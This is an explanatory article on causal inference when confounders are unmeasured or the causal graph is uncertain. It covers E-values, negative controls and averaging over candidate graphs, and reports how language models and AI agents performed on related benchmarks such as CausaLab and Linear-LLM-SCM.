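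All eight leading agents made much the same error on that question in every run. They chose the right formula, but the mediator was one of the variables measured with noise, which weakened its apparent link with the outcome. The same would happen to the 0.18 in the memory example if the sleep scores were unreliable. An interval that reflects only the number of rows doesn't account for this, so adding people would narrow it around the wrong value.

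### When the answer is no

A team that learns its effect isn't identifiable can record the missing variable, if only for new patients. It can switch to a question it can answer with the data, such as the effect on patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. It can also report the range of effects that fit the data, or add and defend an assumption, such as that the effect is the same for every patient. If the obstacle is a single suspected confounder, the team can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

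A language model can help compare these options, but it should give its verdict in a form that others can check. Researchers can ask it for the graph in a file, the program's output, the rule that identifies the effect (adjustment, front-door, the ID algorithm or an instrument) and every assumption that the graph doesn't contain. If the rule relies on an instrument, the answer should also describe the people the effect applies to.

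## When a confounder was not measured or the graph is in doubt

An analyst can use the right formula for a graph and still get the wrong answer if the graph omits a common cause that nobody recorded. In an invented example, older people who skip the flu vaccine are admitted to hospital with a chest infection 1.8 times as often in winter as people who have it, after adjustment for age, sex and known illnesses. The vaccine may be preventing infections. But the records don't include frailty, and frail people may find it harder to get to the clinic and are more likely to be admitted anyway.

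More records of the same kind won't help, because the graph here has arrows between every pair of recorded variables and so implies no independence that a test could contradict, whether or not it includes frailty. In some larger graphs, a failed test is a sign of a hidden common cause, as it was for the chain from exercise through sleep to memory, but a graph that passes every test may still be missing one.

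Published papers can't settle the question either. A language model trained on them can suggest frailty as a possible confounder, but it can't determine how many of the unvaccinated people in this town are frail. It is also unlikely to suggest a confounder that nobody has written about. The usual advice, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), is to base any assumptions about an unmeasured confounder on what subject-matter experts consider plausible.

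### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded to the suggestion that a hidden factor, not smoking, caused lung cancer. They argued that if smokers have nine times the risk, a factor that explains the whole difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found one.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose the vaccine does nothing and frailty multiplies the risk of going into hospital by *b*. If people who aren't frail have risk *r*, a group in which a share *p* is frail has risk *r*(1 + (*b* − 1)*p*). Now let *p* be the share of unvaccinated people who are frail, and let frailty be *a* times as common among them as among the vaccinated. The ratio of the two groups' risks is

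$$\frac{1+(b-1)p}{1+(b-1)p/a}$$

This grows with *p*, so it is largest when every unvaccinated person is frail (*p* = 1), which gives

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that no unmeasured confounder with these two risk ratios can produce a larger gap, whatever kind of variable it is, and that the same holds for several confounders taken together. Setting *a* and *b* to the same value E, and the expression to the observed risk ratio RR, gives a quadratic equation whose solution researchers now call the *E-value*:

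$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For the vaccine, E = 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. Frailty would explain the whole result if every unvaccinated person and a third of the vaccinated were frail, and if 18% of frail people and 6% of others went into hospital. The risk would then be 18% in the unvaccinated group and ⅓ × 18% + ⅔ × 6% = 10% in the vaccinated group, a ratio of 1.8.

If an unmeasured confounder's risk ratio with either treatment or outcome is below 3, its risk ratio with the other must be above 3 to explain away an estimate with an E-value of 3. People often read the E-value as requiring at least 3 with both, which is true only if the two risk ratios are equal.

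| Frailty is more common among the unvaccinated by a factor of | Frailty must multiply the risk by at least |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or less | no value is enough |
| 2 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

A confounder this strong could explain away the result, but it doesn't necessarily do so. If 60% of the unvaccinated and 20% of the vaccinated are frail, and frailty triples the risk, frailty accounts for a ratio of only 1.57. That leaves a ratio of about 1.15 to attribute to the vaccine.

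Whether an E-value of 3 is large depends on the setting. In the earlier drug example, severity was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by at least five. A doctor who thinks the records lack something as important as severity should not be reassured by an E-value of 3. The E-value also ignores sampling error. If the 95% interval around 1.8 runs from 1.2 to 2.7, the same formula applied to 1.2 gives 1.7, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

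The analyst has to invert a ratio below 1 before calculating the E-value. A risk ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25, which gives an E-value of 1.81. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* prints a version of the formula that skips this step and would give 1.20, although its table has the right figure. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 E-values in that test right without being given a formula, but DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23, so a one-line script is safer.

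The four models' interpretations of the numbers agreed less. For smoking and a lung disease, with an E-value of 3.69, ChatGPT and Claude rated confounding an unlikely explanation for the result, while DeepSeek and Gemini rated it possible. DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. The confounders the models suggested also needed checking. All four listed genetic susceptibility to the lung disease, which confounds the comparison only if the same genes influence smoking. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini suggested how well patients stuck to their treatment, which comes after the prescription.

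### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

An unmeasured confounder can show up in outcomes that were measured. Almost no flu circulates in summer, so the flu vaccine should have no effect on summer admissions for chest infections, but frailty still would. If unvaccinated people are also admitted more often in summer, the two groups differ in something other than vaccination. In this example, summer admissions are a *negative control outcome*. A negative control exposure is one that can't affect the outcome under study, such as taking placebo pills in the Coronary Drug Project.

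Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, directly or indirectly, and it must share the confounding the researchers are worried about. Admissions for sports injuries would meet the first condition but would be a poor check for confounding by frailty.

Suppose the adjusted summer ratio is 1.5. Dividing 1.8 by 1.5 gives a ratio of 1.2, which can be credited to the vaccine only if frailty distorts the comparison equally in both seasons. All methods that correct an estimate with negative controls need some assumption like this. Another approach uses many negative controls to measure how far a study's results typically differ from zero effect, then adjusts the p-value. Its original demonstrations used 37 and 67 negative controls.

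A gap in summer doesn't prove that frailty caused it. Frail unvaccinated people may have died over the winter, for example, which changes who is left to compare. A study with no summer gap can still be biased, since two biases can cancel, as *Negative controls* points out.

Language models are well suited to finding candidate negative controls, because the work is mostly reading. For drug exposures, Bots and colleagues list what to look for: the outcome should not appear on the label as a side effect, large studies should have looked for a link and found none, and there should be no convincing case reports or animal evidence. A model can collect passages on each point for a person to check. Researchers should also write down beforehand what result they will count as null, because it is otherwise easy to explain away an awkward one.

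### One estimate per graph

Sometimes an arrow in the graph is in doubt. If nobody can find out whether the hospital in the drug example recorded severity before or after treatment, it is more honest to report both estimates, −0.05 and +0.19, each beside its graph, than to report their average, +0.07, which matches neither graph.

When more arrows are in doubt, a program can list the possible graphs and find an adjustment set for each. Five arrows that may or may not exist give 32 graphs, but many of those share an adjustment set, so the team may need only a few estimates. The range of estimates covers only the listed graphs, so if frailty is missing from all of them, the true effect may lie outside that range.

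*CAUSALGUARD* (2026) presents a method that combines the estimates into a single interval:

1. A language model rates how likely a direct effect is for every ordered pair of variables.
2. A program draws many graphs at random from those ratings, respecting any known time order, and deletes arrows that the independence tests don't support.
3. It weights each graph by its BIC and the model's ratings, then merges graphs with the same adjustment set.
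4. It estimates the effect with each set and averages the estimates by weight.
5. It calculates a rough effect for each person in a group set aside earlier, and makes the interval wide enough to cover about 90% of them.

On five test datasets, average coverage was above 90%. On one about infant health, the intervals averaged 10.9 units wide, compared with about 18 for two methods that ignore the graph. On the Sachs cell data, they were wider than the other methods' intervals, at 4.3 compared with about 2.5.

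The 90% guarantee applies to the weighted average of the estimates, not to the true effect. If every graph on the list is wrong, the interval can reliably cover that average and still miss the true effect. The method also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. The true effect was known for only two of the five datasets.

The language model also contributed little. In small samples of real data, replacing its ratings with uniform or inverted ones changed the interval's width by less than 7%. Its ratings matter most where BIC can't choose between graphs, as with severity and the drug, and there only the dates could correct a wrong rating. By default the program treats every covariate as coming before the treatment, so it wouldn't catch a severity score recorded a week after treatment.

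### Asking a model for the missing strengths

A sensitivity analysis would be more useful if someone could estimate how strong a confounder frailty is. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can supply effect sizes in an easier case, where the graph is correct. The study used seven published graphs with 4 to 13 variables. For each variable, the prompt listed its direct causes, units and possible range, and asked for a linear equation. The researchers then compared the coefficients with those estimated from real data.

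The table shows the error after scaling each variable's coefficients, so that only their signs and relative sizes count. For a single variable, an error of 0 is perfect, 1.4 means no relation to the truth, and 2 means every sign is reversed. Errors accumulate across variables, so larger graphs tend to have higher errors.

| Graph | Variables | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
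| Food security | 4 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Muscle wasting | 6 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Word learning | 8 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 2.27 |
| Algae in lakes | 9 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Soil in earthquakes | 10 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Credit card spending | 12 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.55 |

GPT-5.4's 0.11 is less impressive than it looks because its error on the food graph before scaling was 22.6, almost the same as the 22.7 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 got the proportions about right but the sizes wrong.

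One equation in the paper shows how wrong the sizes can be. Asked for yearly income in units of $10,000, a model answered −10 + 1.5 × age, plus 8 if the person owns a home, and described the result as realistic. Under this equation, a 40-year-old renter would earn $500,000 a year. The automatic range check didn't help because it allowed incomes of up to $5 million.

The larger models also gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Adding one false arrow to the credit card graph usually worsened the other models' scores but improved GPT-5.4's, so its answers probably depend a good deal on the wording. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates for real clinical decisions. They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, and stronger models may well do better.

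A better model would still lack data on frailty in this town. The team could phone 200 people from the records and assess their frailty, or find a hospital that records it. Otherwise, the strongest measured confounder is a reasonable yardstick. If omitting known illnesses barely moves the estimate, frailty would have to matter far more than those illnesses do to change it much. A model can help by finding published risk ratios from similar populations and quoting the sources.

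### Letting an agent choose the experiments

An experiment can answer questions that the records leave open. If a coin toss decides who gets the vaccine, frailty can't influence the choice, and neither can confounders that nobody has thought of. Experiments also show which way an arrow runs. If doctors give a drug at random and the treated patients are sicker a week later than the untreated ones, the arrow runs from the drug to severity.

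*CausaLab* tests whether AI agents can use this. Each agent works in a simulated laboratory with crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another through a hidden graph and hidden equations. The agent sees two earlier records, then changes one property at a time and observes which others change. It may make 12 changes when there are four variables and 24 when there are seven. It then states the graph and predicts the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. Each figure below comes from about 50 graphs.

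| Variables | GPT-5-mini, F1 for arrows | GPT-5-mini, predictions right | GPT-5.2, F1 for arrows | GPT-5.2, predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 90% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 48% | 0.96 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.91 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 24% | 0.84 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.52 | 16% | 0.75 | 64% |

The team also varied the evidence. These are GPT-5.2's results with six variables.

| Evidence | F1 for arrows | Predictions right |
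|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 0.47 | 92% |
| 20 interventions | 0.31 | 82% |
| 5 records and 5 interventions | 0.79 | 74% |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 0.80 | 80% |

With records alone, every arrow that GPT-5.2 drew was right, but it found only a third of the true arrows. It identified all the direct causes of frequency, which was enough for the prediction, and missed most of the other arrows. Interventions showed how the other properties affect one another. *CausaLab* reports that interventions work better after the agent has seen a few records, because the records narrow down the possible graphs, which helps the agent choose what to change. An intervention also changes everything downstream, directly or indirectly, and records in which all the properties differ help to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

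Mixing interventions with records clearly works better than using records alone, but the low score for interventions alone is harder to believe. On four-variable graphs with three interventions and no records, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly, yet its F1 for the direct causes of frequency was 0.32. It could hardly have been right every time without identifying those causes, so the written hypotheses that the team scored probably left out some of what it had inferred.

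Many runs failed because the agent stopped too early. GPT-5-mini typically left about half its interventions unused, and its failed runs often ended with a graph that contradicted its own data. Correct predictions on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60% when it had to check its answer against the data, although with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, 94.4% of the errors that the analysis could attribute came from the choice of experiments rather than the reasoning afterwards (84.5% when the relationships were nonlinear).

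These laboratories are small and their experiments cost nothing. An intervention in *CausaLab* is also weaker than setting a property to a value, because it only shifts the property's baseline and the property's causes still affect it.

### What a model can add to a real experiment

For a real trial, a language model is more useful for listing the explanations that the trial must distinguish. Of the three explanations in the exercise example, two predict an effect of 0.45 and the third, confounding by general health, predicts 0.18. A trial that randomizes exercise needs roughly 100 participants to distinguish 0.45 from 0.18 with 80% power. It can't separate the two explanations that predict 0.45, but a team that only wants to know the effect of exercise doesn't need it to. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) automates a similar division of labour, in which a language model proposes explicit mechanisms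 and a statistical method for designing experiments helps choose what to test.

Language models can also make a randomized trial more precise. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) both use a model's predictions of participants' outcomes, which can draw on free text such as clinical notes. The analysis removes the part of each outcome that the prediction explains. Because participants are assigned at random, bad predictions are equally bad in both groups on average, and with the right estimator they don't bias the result. The gains may be modest. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the trial needs about 9% fewer participants.

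An experiment can still be confounded when a language model simulates the participants. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, someone less active. The two groups then contain different sorts of people, even though they began with the same description and the researcher assigned the coaches.

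Lin and colleagues detected this with negative controls, by asking about traits such as race that no coach could change. The answers differed between conditions in several major model families. Adding details relevant to both the coaching and the outcome to the description reduced the problem, but other details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with real trials, including some on vaccination. Models could reproduce the outcomes people reported without learning how the intervention changed those outcomes, even after further training on related trials and a pilot sample. The models trained on pilot data improved precision only in Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccination. They improved it by up to 15%, and an ordinary regression on the same questions did about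 as well.
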